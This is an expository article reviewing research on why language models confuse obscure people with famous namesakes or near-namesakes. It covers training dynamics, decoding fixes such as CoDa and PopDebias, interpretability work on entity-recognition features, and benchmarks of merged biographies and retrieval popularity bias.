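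However, a network's representations of people or things with similar names are unlikely to behave like random directions. If the network stores facts about them under similar spellings, those facts may overlap far more than average, and extra dimensions may do less to separate them. Larger models could therefore become much better at recalling obscure people with distinctive names while improving more slowly on people whose names resemble famous ones, though nobody has tested this directly.

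### How overshadowing rises and falls during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured overshadowing throughout training instead of only at the end. Their framework, PhantomCircuit, also examines which parts of the network are responsible. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on statements made of random tokens. Each statement had four shared tokens, one distinguishing token and a one-token answer, so L was 5. After each pass through the training data, they measured the relative rate on 500 popular and 500 rare questions.

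The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. Larger models began overshadowing earlier, but they also recovered sooner. A larger model could therefore look worse than a smaller one if tested early in training, and better if tested later. Timing may explain part of the disagreement about the effect of model size, though Zhang and colleagues report training their models until the loss stopped improving.

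Huang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to how much popular and rare statements each contribute to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. At first, popular statements account for most of the loss, so training mostly reduces errors on them. As those errors shrink, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training starts to reduce errors on them too.

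A higher popularity ratio shortened the period of overshadowing, probably because the models had fewer exceptions to learn. This may be why the result seems to contradict the law. The researchers kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements. At six tokens per statement, a training set of 2.6 million tokens holds about 72,000 rare statements at a ratio of 5:1 and only about 4,300 at 100:1. When the researchers used more training data at the same ratio, recovery took longer.

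Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial models never fully recover, because their training data is large and varied and training ends before they have learned all the rare statements. This is plausible, but the experiments cover only small models and artificial data. If they are right, a model trained on a few pages about the schoolteacher may be stuck at the stage where it still gives the popular answer.

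Attention heads control how much each token's processing draws on the other tokens. The input had five tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give the distinguishing token a weight of 0.2. As overshadowing declined, heads that gave it more than 0.2 appeared in the part of the network that handled the task, and some of them disappeared when overshadowing got worse. In one model, a head in the fifth layer passed the distinguishing token's information to the next component, and at that layer the correct answer overtook the popular one.

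The researchers then tried removing the less useful connections. They compared the network's activity on a rare question with its activity on a version with the distinguishing word replaced by "something". They scored each connection by its effect on the correct answer and kept the highest-scoring ones. In their example, a 410-million-parameter model gave the popular answer before this pruning and the correct answer after it. They leave a systematic evaluation to future work, so the example shows that the right answer can be in the weights but not how often pruning would recover it.

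### Contrastive decoding

Repeating the neglected part of the question doesn't reliably fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues tried it on questions about when invented events took place. With a popularity ratio of 100:1, repetition lowered Llama-2's error rate from 70.5% to 64.5%, but at 25:1 the rate rose from 50.4% to 55.6%.

Their 2025 method, CoDa (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), changes how the model picks its next word instead. It needs no further training and works in three steps:

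1. Hide one token of the question at a time and compare the model's next-word probabilities with and without it. If hiding a token hardly changes them, the model may be ignoring that token.
2. For each plausible next word y, compute log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the token hidden).
3. Choose the word with the highest result, which is the word that gains the most from the neglected token.

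CoDa considers only words with at least 1% of the probability of the likeliest word, and it treats words that are plausible only with the full question slightly differently. The following invented figures show the main idea for the question about Emelia Earhart:

| Next word | Probability with the full question | Probability with "Em" hidden | Full ÷ hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| pilot | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
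| teacher | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

A model that picked the most likely word would output "pilot". CoDa would choose "teacher", because that word is ten times as likely when the input includes the unusual spelling.

Zhang and colleagues tested CoDa on two models with seven billion parameters each. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers with CoDa and with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most likely word.

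| Test | Llama-2, ordinary | Llama-2, CoDa | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with an unusual ending requested | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Documents with the usual answer replaced | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random-token statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

In the proverb test, for example, the model has to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". In the document test, the researchers replace the real answer in a passage with another entity, and the model should answer from the passage. CoDa improved every score, but most of its answers were still wrong in six of the eight comparisons above. In the other two, both about invented events, it was right 61% and 65% of the time. It also lowered Llama-2's scores on two general tests, by 1.8 and 1.5 points, and raised them on three others.

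CoDa can recover only what the model has learned. If the model had learned nothing about the schoolteacher, CoDa might still choose a word that the unusual spelling made more likely, such as an occupation common among people called Emelia. That would replace facts about the pilot with an invented one. None of the tests used near-namesakes, so how often this would happen is unknown.

### Popular wrong options

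The models in these experiments are small and old, but newer ones also follow familiar patterns when a question calls for something else. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. The error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

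*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* applies a similar idea to answers that are names. It takes questions from four public datasets and creates several versions of each, changing only how popular the wrong options are, measured by Wikipedia page views. It also tests a correction called PopDebias. The table gives average accuracy for 22 open models.

| Wrong options | Accuracy | Accuracy with PopDebias |
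|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| One very popular and two obscure, with "none of the above" correct | 14.5% | 25.9% |

In the paper's most striking result, one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time on one dataset. It got 69% of those questions wrong, and every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so the 66% mostly reflects its error rate. Average accuracy across the 22 models hardly changed with the popularity of the wrong options. The researchers suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question.

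The evidence that models favor famous answers is clearer in stronger models. On the same dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the wrong options were less popular than the right answer and 58.7% when they were more popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. The questions and right answers were the same in both versions, so the wrong options caused the drop of about nine points. These models had probably learned enough to answer many of the questions correctly, but a famous alternative could still mislead them.

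The effect is smaller on questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". Models chose the very popular option 34% of the time and the correct one 11% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure options, or about 27% each. Fame made an option somewhat more attractive, but the larger problem was that the models usually chose a name when none was correct.

PopDebias lowers each option's probability according to its popularity. It estimates how strongly the model is favouring popular options, as a number b, and multiplies each option's probability by

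1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

In the paper's worked example, b is 0.732. Option A, which is wrong, has a probability of 0.40 and the highest popularity, 0.92, so its score falls to 0.40 × 0.268 = 0.107. Option C, the correct answer, has a probability of 0.20 and a popularity of 0.35, so its score is 0.20 × 0.722 = 0.144, the highest of the four. The method then lowers the model's overall confidence, which does not change the choice.

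The gain of 32 points in the second row of the table is misleading, because the right answer there is always the least popular option, and a rule that always picked that option would score 100%. The gain of 7 points with randomly chosen wrong options is a better guide, though right answers in these datasets also tend to be obscure. PopDebias did not lower accuracy when the right answer was the most popular option. Warning the models not to choose by fame, or asking them to reason step by step, raised accuracy by at most four points in the hardest version.

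The method needs a list of options, a popularity score for each, and some questions with known answers to set b. A chatbot given only a name would first have to build that list by finding who else has the same name or a similar one, and it might miss a person with no Wikipedia page. Even with a complete list, a correction tuned on questions with obscure answers could be too strong when the user means the famous person.

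## How a model registers whether it knows a name

CoDa and PopDebias change which answer a model gives, but a model that has learned nothing about the Nebraska schoolteacher has no right answer to choose. It should decline to answer or ask who she is, which requires some internal signal that her name is unfamiliar. Two research groups have found such signals in language models and changed the models' answers by altering the signals. Most of their tests used distinctive names. The only evidence on near-identical names comes from a few misspellings, and nobody appears to have tracked these signals while a model answered a question about a real person whose name resembles a famous one.

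### Sparse autoencoders

As a model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, and every layer updates the list. A single number rarely has a meaning of its own, because the network spreads each feature over many numbers and uses each number for many features. A feature can be thought of as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list.

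A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to separate these patterns. It converts the list into a far longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

original list ≈ fixed offset + a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + …

Each a is an entry in the long list, and each direction is a pattern the autoencoder has learned. Training penalises the difference between the rebuilt list and the original, and the number of non-zero entries. Because of the second penalty, the autoencoder describes each token with only a few patterns, which often match something a person can name. Researchers work out what an entry stands for by reading the passages that activate it, so the labels are their interpretations.

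Researchers can also turn up a feature by adding its direction, multiplied by some strength α, to the model's list while it is working. This is called steering.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Google's open Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). They later repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs from Wikidata, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a song's artist, and asked the models for those facts. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest. The labels therefore reflect what a model could recall, not how famous the entity was, though lucky guesses probably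 put some entities in the wrong group.

Next they examined the model's activity at the last token of each name, such as "James" in "LeBron James". They scored every feature as

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and did the reverse to find features for unknown entities. A feature that 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones activated would score 0.75. They calculated this separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked each feature by its lowest score, so that a feature that worked only for basketball players would not win. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text. The best features were in the middle layers, with scores in Gemma 2 2B levelling off around layer 9.

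In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity feature was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on "Turquoise Submarine". As a further check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
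|---|---|---|---|
| the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features tend to activate correctly but are far from perfect detectors. Almost half of the new songs did not activate the unknown feature in either Gemma model, though song titles often recur, so some of these may have been familiar from older songs.

How predictable a name is explains very little of the features' behaviour. It was a plausible explanation because "James" is easy to guess after "LeBron", whereas the end of an obscure name is hard to guess. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's activity with the probability the model had given to the token, using a large sample of web text. The strongest correlation in any of the three models was 0.067.

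### Steering a model into refusing or inventing

The autoencoders were trained on base models, which only continue text. Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat versions, whose further training had taught them to decline some questions. They asked each chat model 100 questions about unknown entities and steered it at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that end the user's message.

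Turning up the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question, whatever the type of entity, including one about a well-known basketball player it could otherwise have described. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of the network could produce the unknown-entity direction. Turning up the known-entity feature had the opposite effect in some cases. For example, it led the model to make up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it otherwise declined.

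This last effect was weaker, with the known-entity feature reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a sign of unfamiliarity causes refusals than that a sign of familiarity removes them. They also required strong steering. In Gemma 2 2B, the steering strength was about twice the overall size of the list of numbers being changed, although the researchers also steered with random features at the same strength for comparison.

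### How the signal may affect recall

To answer a question about LeBron James, a model has to move facts about him to the end of the prompt, where it picks its next word. Ferrando and colleagues traced this movement by running the model on a known entity, saving part of its internal activity, and inserting it into a run on an unknown entity. If this brought back the first run's answer, that part must carry the relevant information.

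Researchers found that attention heads in early layers combine information from a name's tokens in its last token, and that heads in later layers move facts from that token to the end of the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, one head in layer 18 raised the probability of "Clippers" and "Raptors" when the name was Kawhi Leonard, who has played for both teams. For the song "Boombastic", it raised the probability of "reggae" and "Jamaican".

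These later heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown feature made them pay less attention to a famous name, and turning up the known feature made them pay more attention to an obscure one. The researchers compared each feature with ten random features in each model. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

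| Feature turned up | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known entity (more attention to the name) | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Unknown entity (less attention to the name) | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The one poor result was for Gemma 2 9B's top unknown feature, and that model's second-best feature passed nine of the ten comparisons. If the account is right, an unfamiliar name makes a chat model more likely to decline to answer and weakens the mechanism the model would have used to find facts. But Ferrando and colleagues measured refusals and attention in separate experiments, so they did not show that the change in attention causes the refusals.

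### Refusing by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they work. They replaced part of the network with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that has 30 million features. This let them diagram which features raise or lower which others as the replacement answers a given prompt. Because the diagram describes the replacement, they tested its predictions by changing the same features in the real model.

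Researchers first tested a model with an invented name, Michael Batkin. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no chat formatting, the model continued with "Pickleball". That is a reasonable guess for a system that continues text, because a sentence like this usually ends with a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of such a person.

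The diagram for the apology contained a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer". Features that respond to almost any chat between a user and an assistant activated this group, which suggests that the model tends to decline unless something prevents it. A second group, for unfamiliar names, also pushed the model toward declining. This group seemed to become active for any name, familiar or not.

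Michael Jordan's name had the opposite effect. It activated features specific to him, which activated more general features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues turned up the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned those features down for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

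The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers also report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose these examples from the successes.

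The third kind of case was a familiar name with a missing fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined the question about Karpathy too.

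In this example, recognition depended on the name, although the question was about one particular fact. The model had learned enough about Karpathy to make a sensible guess in the right field, and weak recognition was enough for it to give that guess as its answer. For an obscure person, a similarly spelled famous name might trigger the same weak recognition.

Models may have a separate signal for doubt about a single fact. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined to answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, the best feature was more active for the wrong answer in about 73% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It was also active on news text about causes still under investigation and undisclosed medical conditions. Such a feature might catch the Karpathy error. It would probably miss a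 clean substitution, such as describing the pilot's birthplace, because the model is confident in the facts and its only error is attaching them to the wrong person.

### How recognition could misfire on a similar name

Together, the two studies suggest how a model asked about Emelia Earhart could confidently answer about Amelia. Researchers have measured most of the steps separately, in different models and usually with a famous person's own name rather than a similar one.

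1. The model links the unusual spelling to the famous person. Yona and colleagues measured this for misspellings of "Barack Obama" in Qwen2.5-7B. Applying it to the real name of somebody else is an inference.
2. The link makes the name register as known. Both studies measured this for correctly spelled famous names. For a similar name it is an inference, and the only direct example goes the other way.
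3. Recognition suppresses the tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by changing the features involved, but not with a similar name.
4. The famous person's facts reach the answer. Experiments on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B support this for famous people. That it happens when the user means somebody else is an inference.

A slightly altered famous name can also register as unfamiliar. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Joordan", the basketball player's name with one extra letter, and on "20 Angry Men", an altered version of the film title *12 Angry Men*. Both examples come from a table that illustrates what the features respond to, and Ferrando and colleagues do not report how often misspelled names activate either feature.

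Yona and colleagues' result for "Barack Obama" seems to conflict with this, but both could be true of the same model. The neurons they found were mostly in the first six layers, whereas the known and unknown features were clearest in the middle layers. A model might connect "Joordan" with the player early on, then register the name as unfamiliar a few layers later. Yona and colleagues also looked only for the neuron that responded most consistently to each spelling, so they could have found the same neuron for a misspelling and the correct name even if the misspelling activated it less strongly.

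Their list of neurons contains better evidence that different entities can share a neuron. "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" had the same top neuron, as did "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activity at the last token of the name. But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" had different top neurons, so names with the same last word don't always share one. The neuron for "Helen of Troy" also failed the researchers' test of whether suppressing it affected facts about her in particular. A person and a city with overlapping names can evidently share a neuron, but these entities are all famous, and the paired ones often appear in the same texts.

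The fourth step has the strongest support. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average internal activity of many entities. Then they switched on the neuron for one entity. Across 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, the start of a right answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. When they switched on a different entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%. They tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, so 63.3% is probably optimistic. Still, activating the neuron often retrieved the right facts without a name in the question. If "Emelia Earhart" activated a neuron for the pilot strongly enough, the model could plausibly answer with facts about the pilot.

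Switching off a model's refusal is not enough to make it confuse an obscure person with a famous one. When Lindsey and colleagues switched it off for Michael Batkin, the model made up a sport, and nothing suggests that it drew on Michael Jordan, who has the same first name. To confuse the two, a model must both treat the name as known and connect it with the famous person. These two conditions give four possible outcomes. The third column of the table is an inference for similar names.

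| Model connects the name with the famous person | Name registers as known | Expected answer | Closest measured case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The famous person's facts | Michael Jordan, correctly spelled |
| Yes | No | A refusal, perhaps mentioning the resemblance | A famous player, with the unknown feature turned up |
| No | Yes | An invention | Michael Batkin, with the known-answer features turned up |
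| No | No | A refusal | Michael Batkin, unaltered |

The second outcome would be the best one for the historian, who could then explain which Earhart she meant.

### Identical names

If an obscure schoolteacher were named Amelia Earhart, a model could confuse her with the aviator even if its recognition features worked correctly, because the name is familiar. A default tendency to decline to answer therefore doesn't prevent the confusion when an obscure person has exactly the same name as a famous one, unless the context changes how the model represents the name.

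Context can separate well-documented entities that share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured how cleanly a model's internal activity grouped mentions by the entity they referred to, including mentions with identical wording. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mentions of the country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia were mixed together at the start and clearly separate by layer 8.

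However, the researchers fed each sentence to the model twice and measured the second copy, when the model had already processed the whole sentence once. At the first mention of a name, the model has only the words before it, because it processes text from left to right. In "Where was the schoolteacher Emelia Earhart born?", "schoolteacher" comes early enough to affect whether the name registers as known. In "Where was Emelia Earhart, the schoolteacher, born?", it comes too late to affect the activity at the name, but it can still affect what the model does at the end of the question. Putting such a clue first may therefore help, but nobody has tested this with the known and unknown features.

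A test of a current model fits the idea that recognising a name allows a model to supply a famous person's facts. Wang and Song tested whether GPT-5.6 Luna would give an ordinary person the occupation of a celebrity with the same name. For the 947 celebrities it had recognised in an earlier test, it did so at a rate 17.2 percentage points higher than for made-up names, while for the 14 it had not recognised, there was no difference. This is weak evidence, because with only 14 names, a model unaffected by recognition would still have made no such errors about 7% of the time. Wang and Song did not examine the model's internal activity.

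### Tests of misspelled and similar names

Work from 2025 and 2026 almost tests the whole chain. Yona and colleagues looked inside a model but did not check whether it would decline to answer. Nishida and colleagues studied only the model's answers. They also asked Pythia-12B whether two names belonged to the same entity, and it did only modestly better than chance. Its links between different forms of a name were therefore incomplete, at least when it had to state them.

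Wang and Song came closest to testing similar names in current models. The models they tested could usually connect a slightly altered name with the celebrity, but almost never attributed the celebrity's details to the person in a text. The altered names also had little effect when the models rated job applicants. When the notes on an applicant were sparse, a celebrity's exact name raised the average leadership rating by 0.22 points out of 10 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.28 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. An altered name raised Gemini's average by 0.06 and made no reliable difference to the other two models' ratings.

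These results suggest that current models can connect a name with a similar famous one without treating the two people as the same, which would be the second outcome in the table above. But the models were given texts that described people in ordinary situations, and were told to use only what was written. When a model is asked about an obscure person without such a text, it has to rely on its memory, and that is where a false sense of recognition would do the most harm.

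A direct test would use pairs of real people with similar names, one famous and one obscure. For each question, researchers would record whether the neuron or features for the famous person became active, whether the model registered the name as known, and whether it declined, answered correctly or described the wrong person. They could then turn down the known-entity features to see whether wrong answers became refusals, as happened with Karpathy. The experiment would also show how many substitutions happen for other reasons, such as the question's wording influencing the answer more than one unusual syllable in the name.

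## Biographies that merge several people

A model that looks up a name may receive pages about several people who share it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave models such pages and asked for a biography. Several models combined facts about two or three people into one biography, and these biographies scored high on the usual measure of factual accuracy. The test, like nearly all the evidence on this kind of merging, covers identical names rather than similar ones.

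### Five hundred shared names

Chiang and Lee took 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and called the collection AmbigBio. On average, each name belonged to 4.6 people with their own articles. For each name, a search program returned the five best-matching 100-word passages from Wikipedia, which together covered about 2.2 people with that name. Chiang and Lee then prompted five models to write biographies using only these passages and to cite them. The models were Llama 2 with 13 billion and with 70 billion parameters, Vicuna, Tulu 2 and ChatGPT.

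Models could see the title of each passage's article, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" or "Dick Hanley (American Football)." The smaller Llama model still wrote about a single Dick Hanley, with the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football player's death year, 1970. A reader would conclude that a swimmer had died at about 34 and would have no reason to doubt it from the paragraph alone.

Some biographies did not merge people who shared a name. One introduced two men named Joseph F. Smith separately, the first as a president of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, born in 1838, and the second as a Pennsylvania politician, born in 1920. Others described only one person.

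### Checking facts against one person

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, measures the accuracy of a long text. A language model splits the text into short statements called atomic facts, such as "Dick Hanley was born in 1936". A checker then looks for each statement in a reference source, usually Wikipedia:

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

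This treats each fact separately, so the Hanley biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore (the D stands for disambiguation), adds two steps before the check:

1. Group the facts by the person they seem to describe, judging as a reader who knows nothing else about the subject.
2. Match each group to the one person in the source whom it fits best, which is a form of entity linking.
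3. Count a fact as correct only if that person's page supports it.

One model's biography of John Hemming starts with a historian and explorer of that name, then adds a school that a second John Hemming attended and an Oxford degree that a third earned. Every statement is true of one of the three men, so the FActScore is 100%. But a reader would take them all to be about the explorer, whose page supports only 71% of them, so the D-FActScore is 71%.

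D-FActScore detects merging but not substitution. If a user asked about the swimmer and got an accurate life of the football player, both scores would be 100%, because neither depends on whom the user meant. The scores also don't measure whether a text connects its facts correctly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, where both facts are true but the second doesn't explain the first.

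Both scores also depend on who has a Wikipedia page. If one of the merged people has none, FActScore counts that person's facts as unsupported, and D-FActScore matches the text to somebody who does have a page. A biography that mixed the Nebraska schoolteacher with the pilot would lose points on both scores for its facts about the schoolteacher, even if the user had asked about the schoolteacher.

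### How often the models merged people

Three freelance fact-checkers scored 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models. A biography contained about 21 facts on average. The last two columns give averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop | People a reader could tell apart | People whose facts it used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
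| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The correction lowered the two open models' scores by 8 to 17 points. Llama's biographies almost always looked like one person's life, but drew on 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually described each person separately, so its last two figures nearly match. Its score still fell by 6.2 points.

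The correction also reversed the ranking of the open models. Llama beat Tulu by 2.9 points on FActScore but lost to it by 4.8 on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, so its individual facts were accurate, while Tulu copied less closely but merged different people less often.

The exact sizes of the drops are less certain than the pattern. Two checkers independently scored a tenth of the biographies. They agreed at least 90% of the time on how many people a biography seemed to describe, but only 74% to 85% of the time on whether a given fact had support.

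To cover all 500 names and all five models, Chiang and Lee automated the scoring with GPT-3.5. The automatic scores were up to 8 points higher than the human ones, but the three models scored both ways ranked in the same order. On the automatic scoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 86.4 and the 13-billion-parameter version got 86.0. The larger model included facts about more people (2.1 per biography, against 1.6) but didn't separate them any better.

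Fame did not explain whom the models wrote about. When the passages covered several people but the biography described only one, that person had the most Wikipedia page views in only 45% to 55% of cases, about what a random choice between two people would give. The models' prior toward famous people, which accounts for many errors when a model works from a name alone, therefore seems to have mattered little once passages were available. It may still have affected which passages the search returned.

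All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence of how often current models merge people. But the AI Overview about Ashley MacIsaac contained the same kind of error in late 2025.

### Accurate citations for a false life

A biography can merge two people even if every sentence has an accurate citation. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their own cited sources support, and like FActScore, it scores each statement separately. If a biography cites the swimmer's page for the birth and the football player's page for the death, both citations are accurate, so citation recall misses the error. Bing's summary about Jeffery Battle had the same flaw, according to his complaint.

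Chiang and Lee present this as a weakness in the measure and did not observe it in their data. Citation recall for the five models was between 55% and 73%, so the merged biographies lacked the near-perfect citations that would make them most misleading. A model that cited its sources better could produce more convincing merged biographies unless it also got better at telling people apart. A reader checking one would need to compare the cited pages with one another as well as with the sentences they support.

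### Searches that favour the better-known person

A search system can retrieve the wrong page before the language model reads anything. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested this with AmbER sets, which are collections of questions about entities that share a name. Each question contains enough information to identify the right entity. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" can only be about a trombonist, because the president with that name has no instrument listed in Wikidata. One search system, BLINK, ranked the president's page first, the page of his assassin John Wilkes Booth second, and the trombonist's page sixth.

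Of the sets, 2,093 are about people and 5,237 are about other things, such as films, songs and companies. In each set, the researchers compared how systems did on questions about the entity with the most page views and on questions about the others. The table shows the results for questions about people. TF-IDF matches words and gives rare ones more weight, DPR uses a neural network to compare meanings, and BLINK and Bootleg are entity-linking systems.

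| System | Right page first, most popular person | Right page first, less popular people | Namesake's page above the right one, most popular person | Namesake's page above the right one, less popular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Every system did worse on the less popular people. Bootleg, the best system, failed to rank the right page first for 40.9% of the questions about them, and in about 70% of those failures it ranked a namesake's page higher. DPR failed on 92.1% of the questions but ranked a namesake's page above the right one in only 27.0% of the questions, so most of its failures were of another kind.

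A system can favour famous people without learning from a skewed collection of text. TF-IDF only counts words, yet it had one of the largest gaps between results for famous people and results for their lesser-known namesakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular people have longer articles, which gives the words of a question more chances to match. A system's gap also tended to be larger when the two namesakes' page views were further apart.

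The questions were easy for humans. Seven volunteers answered about 120 of them by choosing among three candidate pages. They picked the right page every time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for the rest. The best systems scored 79.6% on questions about people and 74.1% on the rest.

Chen and colleagues also tested the model that reads the page and extracts the answer. On questions about things other than people, it scored 85.1 for the most popular entities and 81.8 for the rest when given the right page. With 20 passages from DPR, it scored 31.3 and 20.4. They concluded that the search caused the bias and that the reading model was largely free of it. That conclusion applies to a reader given one correct page, and it may not hold when the search returns correct pages for everyone with the name.

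### Pages about several people at once

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) studied this second problem in *AmbigDocs*. They built about 36,000 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each question contains an ambiguous name and comes with several passages, each about a different entity and giving a different answer. The full names often differ, as with "Judge Day", which could mean Charles Bernard Day, Edward William Day or William Louis Day. The model had to answer from up to five of these passages.

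An ideal answer names each person and gives the fact that goes with them. Lee and colleagues sorted the other answers by what was missing. The table shows the results once the prompt included two worked examples of ideal answers.

| Type of answer | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every answer, each with its entity named | 58.6% | 10.1% | 43.5% | 21.5% |
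| Partial: some of the answers, with the entities named | 24.0% | 48.6% | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| Ambiguous: one answer, without making clear whose it is | 3.4% | 15.0% | 3.3% | 19.3% |
| Merged: several answers, at least one without its entity | 12.8% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| None | 1.2% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 6.1% |

A smaller Llama model described a Senator Grundy who served in the US Senate from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838, merging Joseph R. Grundy with the earlier senator Felix Grundy. Unlike in the Hanley example, a reader can spot the error from the dates.

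The worked examples helped GPT-4 considerably. Without them, it gave complete answers 38.9% of the time and merged ones 21.0%. Chiang and Lee had also tried worked examples with ambiguous names and found no consistent benefit. Their examples showed a biography of one person, whereas Lee and colleagues' examples showed how to present two. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different tasks and mostly different models. It fits the idea that a model needs examples of answers that keep people separate, and that examples with ambiguous names alone are not enough.

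GPT-3.5 covered nearly everyone in its passages in the AmbigBio study, but in AmbigDocs it gave a complete answer only one time in ten. Its AmbigDocs answers averaged about 18 words before the examples were added, and it often gave one correct answer and stopped. A short factual question, unlike a request for a biography, may prompt a model to give a single answer.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, ran a similar test, WhoQA, with 5,152 questions about entities that have exactly the same name. One question is about the occupation of George Washington, a name that Wikipedia lists for a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Each question has two to eight different answers, and a response counts as correct only if it includes all of them. The models answered from each passage alone, then from all the passages together, and then from all of them with a warning and examples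 of conflicting answers.

| Model | One passage | All passages | All passages, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
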